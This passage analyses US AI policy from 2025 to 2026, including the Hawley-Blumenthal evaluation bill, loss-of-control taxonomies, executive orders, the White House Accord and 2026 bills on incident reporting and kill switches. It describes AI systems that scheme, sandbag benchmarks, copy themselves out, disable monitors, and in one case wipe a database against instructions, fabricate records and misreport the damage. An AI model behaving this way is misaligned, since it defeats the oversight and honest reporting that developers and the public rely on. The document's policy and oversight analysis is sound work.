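The bill leaves unclear when developers' duties would begin. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post giving its author's own views, objected that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The objection is correct for the ban, which applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. The duty to take part may start sooner, because the bill counts people as developers once they take "steps to initiate a training run". But it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model still in training may not have reached that total.

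The bill would give the Secretary 90 days after enactment to set up the programme, but its ban on deployment has no delay. Read literally, the bill would put companies with large models already on the market in violation until there was a programme for them to join. Officials would be unlikely to fine them, but a sentence delaying the ban until the programme opened would have removed the doubt.

### The plan for Congress, and nationalization

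The Energy Department's tests would include attacks by red teams as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors", using jailbreaks at least as good as those expected in the real world. Where feasible, independent third parties would also assess the models in classified settings. Each developer would get a report on the risks found in its system. The department would then recommend ways to contain a dangerous model.

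Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, and then update it every year. Since the programme might take 90 days to set up, the first version would rest on about nine months of testing. The recommendation would have to cover licences, certification, a possible new agency, and continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. It would also include test findings on self-replication, scheming, the potential for weaponization and the ability to automate AI development.

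The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on deployment would then have little effect, because it depends on participation in the programme.

If artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the bill would require the department to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The requirement would not give anyone the power to seize a company, and Congress would need to pass another law to carry out most of the options.

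Hawley and Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of these characteristics, or that people could easily modify to have them:

1. It can let a device or software work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It could potentially modify or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get round human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

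A system must meet all three conditions to count as a superintelligence. A chess program fails the second, however well it plays, and a model that answers hard questions but can't work unsupervised fails the first. The second condition sets a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests, since matching humans is enough. The third makes danger part of the definition, so a system far more intelligent than any human would not qualify if it were certain to stay under control. It also uses the words "potentially" and "plausibly", so two experts could test the same model and disagree about whether it qualified.

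### Six kinds of adverse incident

The tests would collect data on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", which is an incident that involves any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk of "weaponization" by foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist groups or other enemies of the US government
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
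- scheming behaviour
- an attempt to carry out any of these

This list covers the model's own behaviour much better than earlier federal texts did, but its treatment of weapons is weaker in one respect. Biden's order, NIST's guidance and Romney's bill all named chemical and biological weapons, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill leaves "weaponization" undefined and ties it to adversaries of the government. The term clearly covers a foreign spy who steals a model, but it may not cover a man who uses a chatbot's recipe to poison his neighbours, because he is not an adversary of the government.

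The item on civil liberties uses "and" where "or" was presumably intended, so an incident would have to damage civil liberties, competition and labour markets together. Even if that were corrected, a red team could test in a laboratory whether a model lies, but not whether it will put people out of work.

Including attempts is a good idea, because a severity floor would exclude warnings such as a model trying and failing to copy itself. But the wording fits badly with the rest of the list, since it is unclear what an attempt to carry out a "risk" would be.

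### Seven kinds of loss of control

A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the seven things in the table. The examples are invented.

| What the system does | A trivial case that might qualify | A serious case |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | Writes 300 words when told to write 200 | Attacks a website after being told to stay offline |
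| Deviates from rules set by its designers or operators | Swears at a customer | Explains how to make nerve gas |
| Alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorization | Extends a time limit on its own task | Removes its own spending limit |
| Operates beyond its intended scope | A shopping assistant helps with homework | Copies itself to an outside server |
| Pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend | Recommends sensational videos to win clicks | Gathers money and computing power for itself |
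| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | Skips a routine log entry | Disables the software that monitors it |
| "Otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity" | None | Causes a disaster in a way nobody foresaw |

Only the last of the seven items mentions harm. The bill lists the items as separate alternatives, so the harm requirement probably doesn't apply to the other six, though a developer's lawyer might argue that the word "otherwise" extends the requirement to them. As written, an ordinary software fault could count as a loss of control.

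The definition also requires only that a system misbehave, whereas "loss of control" usually implies that people can't reliably correct or stop it. If a chatbot ignores a user's request but gives the right answer when he notices and repeats it, the episode still meets the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario.

The references to "designers or operators" create another difficulty, because the two may want different things. Suppose a business that runs a chatbot tells it to insult a rival, but the chatbot's designer has forbidden insults. The bill would count either response as a loss of control, because the chatbot would break its designer's rules by obeying and disobey its operator by refusing.

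Jailbreaks have features of both misuse and loss of control. When a user tricks a model into giving him a forbidden recipe, the model has broken its designer's rules, so the incident qualifies as loss of control under the Act's definition. But the danger comes from the user, and the model is doing what he asked.

### Scheming, and where it overlaps

The Act defines scheming as "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators", such as hiding the system's "true capabilities and objectives" or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

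This definition is better than the one for loss of control. It covers a model that deliberately does badly on a test, a case that the October 2026 guidance from NIST and the security agencies left unclear. It also excludes honest mistakes, because "to deceive" implies a purpose, but having to show purpose makes scheming hard to prove. If a model wrongly reports that it has finished a task, testers would need evidence beyond the false statement to tell whether it was hiding a failure or was mistaken. The bill also doesn't define "operators", so it isn't clear whether lying to a member of the public counts.

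Subverting oversight appears under both loss of control and scheming. Loss of control requires the system to actually subvert the mechanism, whereas scheming requires only a deceptive attempt. A model that openly switches off its monitor has therefore escaped control without scheming, while one that secretly tries to and fails has only schemed. The general item on attempts covers an open attempt that fails and, in theory, even an attempt to attempt. These differences would matter little in practice, because all of these cases are on the same list of things to test for.

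### Why a broad definition does limited harm here

The bill uses the term "adverse AI incident" only to tell the Energy Department what to collect data on. It would not require anyone to report such an incident or fine anyone for having one. The fines depend on whether a company took part in the bill's evaluation program and handed over its materials, and on whether it released a model without doing so. These questions are fairly easy to answer, but the bill never defines "participate", and that vagueness could cost a company money.

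If the definition is too wide, testers can set trivial cases aside and focus on models that disable their monitors. A company with a duty to report could not do the same. For example, if a chatbot had 10 million conversations a day and ignored an instruction in one of every 10,000, its developer would have to report 1,000 incidents a day. If each missed report cost $1 million, the company would either report everything, making the few important reports hard to find, or interpret the definition as narrowly as its lawyers thought they could defend.

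The definition's breadth would still cause problems. The department has to measure how likely an adverse incident is for each system, and under this definition the likelihood for any widely used chatbot is close to 100 percent, a figure that would be useless to Congress. Officials would have to sort incidents by seriousness themselves, and the bill has no scale for doing so. The definition could do more damage if Congress later copied it into a law that punishes incidents.

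### The older "adverse incident"

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 outline had already called for companies to report adverse incidents, but it did not define the term. The U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), which covered AI that federal agencies buy and use, did define it. Gary Peters, who had worked on the 2022 catastrophic risk bill, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the bill in June 2024. It lapsed at the end of that Congress.

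Peters and Tillis defined an adverse incident by its results. It was any incident or malfunction of AI that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of nine outcomes:

- harm affecting rights or safety
- death or damage to someone's health
- material or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- material damage to property or the environment
- loss of a mission-critical system
- failure of an agency's mission
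- denial of a benefit or service to someone who would have been eligible
- denial of a job, contract or grant that someone would otherwise have been offered
- any other consequence that the director of the White House budget office added with public notice

Before buying AI for a high-risk use, an agency would have had to include a contract term requiring the supplier to report any adverse incident, explain its cause and provide the relevant data. The agency could also suspend the system if the risks became unacceptable.

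The two definitions differ greatly in which events they cover. If a benefits system wrongly turns away a disabled applicant, the 2024 bill covers it, but the 2025 bill does so only if the system broke its instructions or fitted one of the other categories. If a model copies itself to an outside server and harms nobody, that is a loss of control under the 2025 bill, but it probably wouldn't meet any of the first eight tests in the 2024 bill.

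Peters and Tillis's approach is better suited to a reporting duty, since a supplier can usually tell whether somebody died or lost a benefit. It would be poor guidance for a testing laboratory, which tries to catch bad behaviour before it has consequences.

### Apollo's degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) were mainly concerned about the lack of a severity scale. Their paper, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, was published by Apollo Research, which had tested o1 for deception, and quoted the bill's definition among several others. They warned that without a workable definition, people might be "crying wolf" over minor events, and the public might stop believing in the serious ones.

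They began with 130 publications. Forty scenarios in them fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, including the bill's, but only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate what they would cost. Stix and colleagues rated each by severity (how many people it hurts, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). They arrived at three categories:

| Category | What it covers | Concrete scenarios found |
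|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that is easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. The researchers adjusted that figure for inflation. They converted dollars to a score with a logarithmic formula, where *D* is the estimated cost:

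score = 100 × log(*D*) / log(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion scores 100. Each tenfold increase in damage adds about seven points.

Under this scheme, a deviation does not count as a loss of control. The researchers gave two examples. In one, a coding system wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both systems broke instructions or rules, so both cases would be loss-of-control scenarios under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

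The taxonomy is useful, but its boundary rests on weak evidence. The researchers argued that loss of control must involve more than $1.4 billion because every concrete scenario they found was above that amount. But people who write about losing control of AI naturally pick disasters, so their scenarios are a poor guide to where the concept begins. The researchers also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, which puts every point on a single line. The graph therefore can't separate a brief catastrophe from a small problem that nobody can stop, although the two axes were meant to do this.

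A dollar threshold also excludes near misses, such as an escaped copy that engineers delete in time. The researchers recognised this, and wrote that some deviations might be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse. Testers should look for such deviations, so the bill's lower threshold suits its purpose. The $1.4 billion threshold might be more useful for deciding when the government should treat an event as a national emergency.

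### Warning signs instead of incidents

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a different approach to the same problem. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for enemy attacks. Analysts list the signs they would expect before an attack, then record the ones that appear.

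They defined loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition does not require that the operator be unable to intervene. They treated misbehaviour alone as a possible warning sign and proposed seven such signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

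"Scheming" here means secretly pursuing goals that differ from the developer's while appearing to behave, which is narrower than the bill's definition. If a model lied to its operator about a failed task but had no secret goal, that would count only as deception here, but as scheming under the bill.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then graded the danger:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
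| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Multiple real incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread real incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections failing, large-scale harm |

This is closer to what the Energy Department would need, because it allows a low bar for recording an event and a high one for raising the alarm. But the levels still need work. The report also describes the wiped database, adding that the system created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed the damage couldn't be undone. The researchers saw three signs in that case (deception, self-preservation and scheming), along with concealment and measurable harm. That meets every condition for level 4 except widespread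 incidents, even though they called the event isolated and quickly contained. They didn't make clear whether a level requires all of its conditions or just one.

They also assume a lot about the system's motives. The fake records are good evidence that it produced false information, but weaker evidence that it foresaw human intervention and acted to prevent it. The Energy Department would face the same difficulty whenever it had to decide whether a false statement counted as scheming.

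### The sponsors' reasons and the objections

The sponsors' statements on the bill in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office, do not mention loss of control, scheming or superintelligence. Hawley said that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal complained that companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products, and wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, jobs and civil liberties. He added that the public would get the information it needed, although the bill requires no public report and would give the findings to the developers and Congress.

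The senators may have thought that emphasizing jobs would win more support than emphasizing rogue AI. That choice also fits Hawley's record, since in 2023 he used "control" to mean the power of a few companies.

Groups worried about advanced AI noticed the other half of the bill. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* puts the tests for weaponization and loss of control first. The MIRI post called the bill "an exciting step" and praised it for considering nationalization as an option. Besides raising the gap before deployment, the post said the plan for Congress should address superintelligence built abroad, probably through international agreements. That criticism is fair, because the bill treats superintelligence as a possible threat to all of humanity but tests only systems with some connection to American commerce.

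On the other side, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted the White House's general warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. The bill's direct costs are probably modest for companies that cooperate, since they can't fail the tests. Delay is a bigger worry, because models go out of date within months and a month spent waiting for officials to say what else they need could matter.

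*Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, makes the best legal objection. It argues that although the bill gives the department no regulatory powers, compulsory disclosure backed by a fine makes it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to become an active one. That prediction is too strong, because Congress would have to act again. Still, the bill requires the department to recommend licensing rules and oversight structures, so growth into regulation is part of its design. *Review* also points out that the bill provides no new money. Classified tests of the largest models need scarce experts and a lot of computing power, so an underfunded programme could collect companies' secrets without learning much from them.

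### Senator Blackburn's draft and the bill's prospects

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor on 19 March 2026, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggests that her support might help the bill get a hearing, because she sits on the committee and chairs one of its subcommittees, but that industry opposition could still stop it. Another tracking page, Legisletter's *S. 2938*, lists both cosponsors but no action after the referral in September 2025. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

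Senator Marsha Blackburn had meanwhile put the idea into a much larger proposal of her own, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. A December 2025 summary from her office includes an Energy Department programme with the same name as Hawley's, which would collect data on "adverse AI incidents" such as loss of control. Title VI of her March 2026 discussion draft also includes the programme. MeriTalk reported that certain developers would have to take part and submit advanced systems for testing. An endorsement quoted in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by her office, says the draft would also make CAISI permanent, so two federal bodies might test the same models.

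These summaries show that Blackburn adopted the programme and its vocabulary. They omit the seven kinds of loss of control and the definition of scheming, so they don't show whether she copied those word for word. The FRONTIER Act, a later bill, uses "critical safety incident" for the events a developer must report.

Blackburn's version drew heavier criticism, mostly because it covered so much else. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 291-page draft "a kitchen sink of internet and AI regulation". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objected to the draft's copyright rules and to having the Energy Department study nationalization. That study is one item in a list of research tasks in Hawley's bill, but it gave opponents of Blackburn's draft, which also covers chatbots, copyright and children's safety, one more reason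 to reject the whole package.

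## Enacted law and presidential documents, December 2025 to late 2026

While Hawley and Blumenthal's bill waited in committee, Congress passed a provision on very advanced AI that applies only to the Pentagon. It is section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The section required the Secretary of Defense to set up, by 1 April 2026, an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

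The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and assess how far rival countries have got. It must also write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including how people will oversee them. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and will disband at the end of that year.

Unlike a compute threshold, the phrase "more advanced than any that exist" can't go out of date. But nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so the committee can only plan. Its plans also cover only what the department itself uses, so a company that lost control of a model in its own laboratory would have no obligation to the committee.

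The fiscal 2027 act, which may include the Senate committee's limits on AI in nuclear launches, was still unfinished in mid-November 2026. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain, because Democrats had won both chambers and Republicans would control Congress for only a few more weeks. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and defence spending at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress doesn't finish by early January, the bills lapse and the next Congress has to start again.

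### Executive Order 14365 and the March framework

On 11 December 2025, a week before he signed the defence act, Trump tried to limit state regulation of AI through Executive Order 14365. Congress had refused to do this in July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later order says Order 14365 was meant to protect innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

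The order has no provision on catastrophic risk. Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws. He listed subjects the draft should leave to the states, such as child safety and a state's own use of AI, but not catastrophic risk. The omission matters because some states have gone further than Congress. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, requires developers to report certain incidents, including a loss of control that injures someone.

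A draft of the order, leaked in November 2025, attacked the California law for relying on speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed version dropped that passage and singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The administration's early opposition therefore focused on a discrimination law rather than one about catastrophic risk, although nothing in the order protects California's law.

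On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework is vague about serious risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the framework's advice to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry. "Potential concerns" could include a model escaping its developer's control, but the phrase does not specify what a bill should cover.

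There is a good case for a national rule on this subject in particular, since state borders would not contain an escaped model. The financial case is weaker. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast people adopt AI.

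The bigger problem is that the administration began attacking state rules before there was a federal rule to replace them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the state laws stand until a court or Congress acts. House members are still arguing over how much state law a federal law should override.

### Covered frontier models

By mid-2026 the administration was worried more specifically about hacking. Klare attributed its change of mind partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in computer code that hackers might use it to break into sensitive systems. He also mentioned rogue behaviour, in which models got round the limits their makers had set. The criteria in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, cover hacking but not rogue behaviour.

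The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a category called the "covered frontier model". It doesn't define the category by size, compute or purpose. Several agencies had until 1 August to do the following:

1. Build a classified benchmark of the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. Set the score at which a model counts as covered. The director of the NSA makes this decision after consulting other officials.
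3. Design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies.
4. Let the developer give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a single day and still be within the framework. The threshold may also stay secret, because the benchmark is classified. Secrecy makes it harder for a foreign rival to learn what the NSA considers dangerous, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether officials set the threshold too high.

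The designation leaves out biological and chemical weapons, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would not be covered if it was bad at hacking. This makes the order narrower than Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which included those weapons as well as evasion of human control.

A test of hacking skill would still catch some of the models most likely to escape, since breaking out of a secure computer usually takes such skill. But it measures what a model can do on request, and provides little evidence of what the model will do unasked. A model that deliberately did badly on the benchmark could score below the threshold, and the order doesn't direct anyone to check for this.

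The timing is also wrong for loss of control. The government gets access shortly before a developer shares its model with outsiders, which suits the worry that a hacker will misuse the model. The agents that broke out of tests in the summer of 2026 did so while their developers were still training or testing models, so a company could have that kind of accident months before the government's 30 days began.

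The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and mentions "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". This clearly covers a criminal who sends an agent to steal medical records. It is harder to apply when an agent breaks in without instructions, because the main computer crime law generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally.

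### No licences

Section 3 of the order ends with a clause providing that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump had been due to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), which also reported that several technology executives had objected. The Washington Times (2026) described the May draft as proposing voluntary government prescreening.

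The clause only limits how officials can read one section of the order. It doesn't stop Congress from passing an AI licensing law or the president from using some other power. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies would presumably consider that when deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing.

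The service warned that the scheme could miss something if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that federal computers holding secrets about many companies' models would attract thieves. Funding is another weak point, because the order relies on existing funds and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse meant to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

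These are fair criticisms, but the scheme might work reasonably well for hacking. Developers have reason to take part because they don't want to be blamed for an attack on a hospital, and the NSA knows more about such attacks than they do. They have less incentive if testing might reveal that a model deceives its own developer, because that discovery could delay a valuable product and the order offers them no expert help with the problem.

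### The June national security memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's NSM-25. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the national security agencies to make the best frontier models "broadly available" to their staff. It also requires AI to be "controllable", which would rule out a model that resists correction. But this requirement applies only to AI the government adopts, and the memorandum's public text includes no test for controllability.

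NSPM-11 also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA to work with companies to secure data centres and advanced AI against theft and sabotage. This work can include joint testing. Some of the same measures would also help to contain a model.

Some of the memorandum's provisions on control concern companies. In February 2026 Anthropic had insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to run autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules, and declared the company a "supply chain risk". NSPM-11 lets agencies end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the administration's policy. It also bans the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but Klare's account of the dispute shows that the government wants to set the limits itself.

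The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum describes a chain of command from the American people through the president to the soldier, in which commanders and agency heads remain accountable. This establishes who is responsible if a model misbehaves, but it doesn't help commanders notice the misbehavior.

### What "super intelligence" means

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Executive Order 14434, reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, presents the new term as a better description of what frontier systems can do, but for now it defines the term the same way the 2020 statute defines artificial intelligence.

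So calling a system "super intelligence" under this order doesn't indicate how capable or dangerous it is, and the term could cover a hospital's scheduling program. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, by contrast, artificial superintelligence must at least match humans at most tasks and be potentially able to evade their control. Anyone who searches federal documents for "super intelligence" after September 2026 will find rules on ordinary software, which could easily mislead readers who came to the subject through the debate on extinction.

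A new legal definition may follow. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump proposed wording for a law. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require him to publish the proposal, and that only Congress can change the statute. A new definition could alter which products fall under existing AI laws, so the renaming may eventually have legal effects. Until then, it mostly affects the wording officials use. On 8 October, Trump went further and posted that the White House regards people who use the old term as "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty.

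### The White House Accord

On the same day as the renaming order, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the title, its commitments are about "frontier models", and the signatories wrote that "every company that is training and deploying" them should have strong internal controls.

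The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord. The most important commitment is to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The companies also promised to stop their models from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways".

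This goes beyond misuse, because alignment concerns the model's own aims and the last promise covers a model that breaks into a computer when nobody asked it to. That promise applies however minor the incident. If a model copied itself to an outside server during training and engineers deleted the copy two days later, the company would have broken the promise, but Executive Order 14409 would not have covered the event.

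Scheming is less clearly covered. A company that monitors alignment ought to look for deception, but the phrase "around areas like cybersecurity" might limit the search to a few subjects. A model that hid its abilities on a test without accessing another computer would not break the promise about hacking. The examples also omit nuclear and radiological weapons, though the word "like" means the list could include them.

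The accord has four layers. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced dates for them, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models and prevent unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
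| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The outside auditor is the best part of the accord, because AI companies have mostly checked their own work. But the auditor assesses whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a weak monitor works as intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet to write standards themselves.

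The four layers do not require a company to report incidents to the government, publish audits or stop training a model that fails an audit. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. An independent committee is better than none, and its directors can be strict, but they also have a duty to shareholders who may want the product released.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it could still acquire some legal force. Arnold & Porter warn that a company that breaks such a promise may face a claim for deceptive practices. If the company is publicly traded, the Securities and Exchange Commission might treat the broken promise as a false statement to investors. Customers could also write the four layers into contracts, and judges could use them as evidence of what a careful company does. All of this takes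 time and works only if someone outside the company finds out that it broke its promise.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he is a corporate lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission and has experience in cybersecurity but none as an AI researcher.

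The Force has 120 days, until around February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Trump told it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. According to the Wall Street Journal, its charter leaves industry mainly responsible for managing risk. The Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports, citing the Journal, that the Force will review how companies now report hacks, breaches and other incidents to the government, then recommend improvements that need no new law.

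That review could matter for loss of control, since "other incidents" might include an agent that escaped by itself. In mid-October the Force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan noted earlier that month in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it would have to persuade a company to comply or find an agency whose existing powers cover the case.

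The Justice Department has such powers and set up its own task force under a memorandum of 13 October. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the task force's purpose as preventing misuse by foreign states, international criminals, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A developer whose model escaped through carelessness is not an obvious target unless the carelessness broke a law.

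### Voluntary or binding

The administration's main reason for voluntary measures is the race with other countries. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", arguing that being first would leave the United States better able to deal with AI's dangers. This argument makes sense if the danger is a Chinese cyberattack, but it is much less convincing for loss of control, because the leading country will also be the first to run a model that nobody yet knows how to control.

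Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason, calling AI leaders' warnings of extinction alarmist and unhelpful. He argued that "it is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility", as quoted in The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. He has a point, since developers understand their models better than any official does. But they can accept responsibility and still be regulated, as Blumenthal's example of airlines that must report accidents shows.

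Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that might constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

Speed is probably the strongest argument for the accord, though officials seem to have emphasized it less than other arguments. Six companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months. By then, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had spent more than a year in committee. A voluntary promise can also use a word like "alignment" without defining it, whereas a statute with fines needs a definition a court can apply.

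People who want binding rules can point to what happened after the last set of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Biden obtained safety commitments from similar companies in July and September 2023. Three years later, AI agents were breaking into other people's computers. The commitments were not enough to prevent this, though they may have prevented worse, and a law might have failed too.

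State legislators have responded with statutes that require safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, said in February 2026 that "the political winds have shifted in our direction". A Quinnipiac poll partly supports him, since 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for AI. But polls like this don't show which guardrails people want, and many respondents may have been thinking of jobs or electricity prices.

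The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but gave no date or condition. The Congressional Research Service asked Congress more directly whether safety concerns now justify federal requirements to test some models before release. The president may not need a new law just to collect information. He could try to use the Defense Production Act, the basis of the January 2024 survey, to demand reports of escapes.

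## Bills of 2026 on incident reporting and emergency shutdown

Two House bills from the summer of 2026 would create a legal duty to report escapes by AI models, and one of them would also let the government order a model shut down. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, on 25 June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Four weeks later, he and Ted Lieu, the Democrat who had co-chaired the House task force, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

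### What a developer would have to report

Moran's bill leaves the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models it covers. The Secretary would have 180 days to set thresholds for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those thresholds could use capability or any other measure, but the Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things on the bill's list of reportable activity:

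| Paragraph | What triggers a report | Must the possible harm be serious? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting" to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or modification, or gain unauthorized access | No |
| B | Theft of the weights, an attempted theft with a credible chance of success, or signs that a model is trying to move its own weights out | No |
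| C | The ability to give material help with cyberattacks on important systems | Yes |
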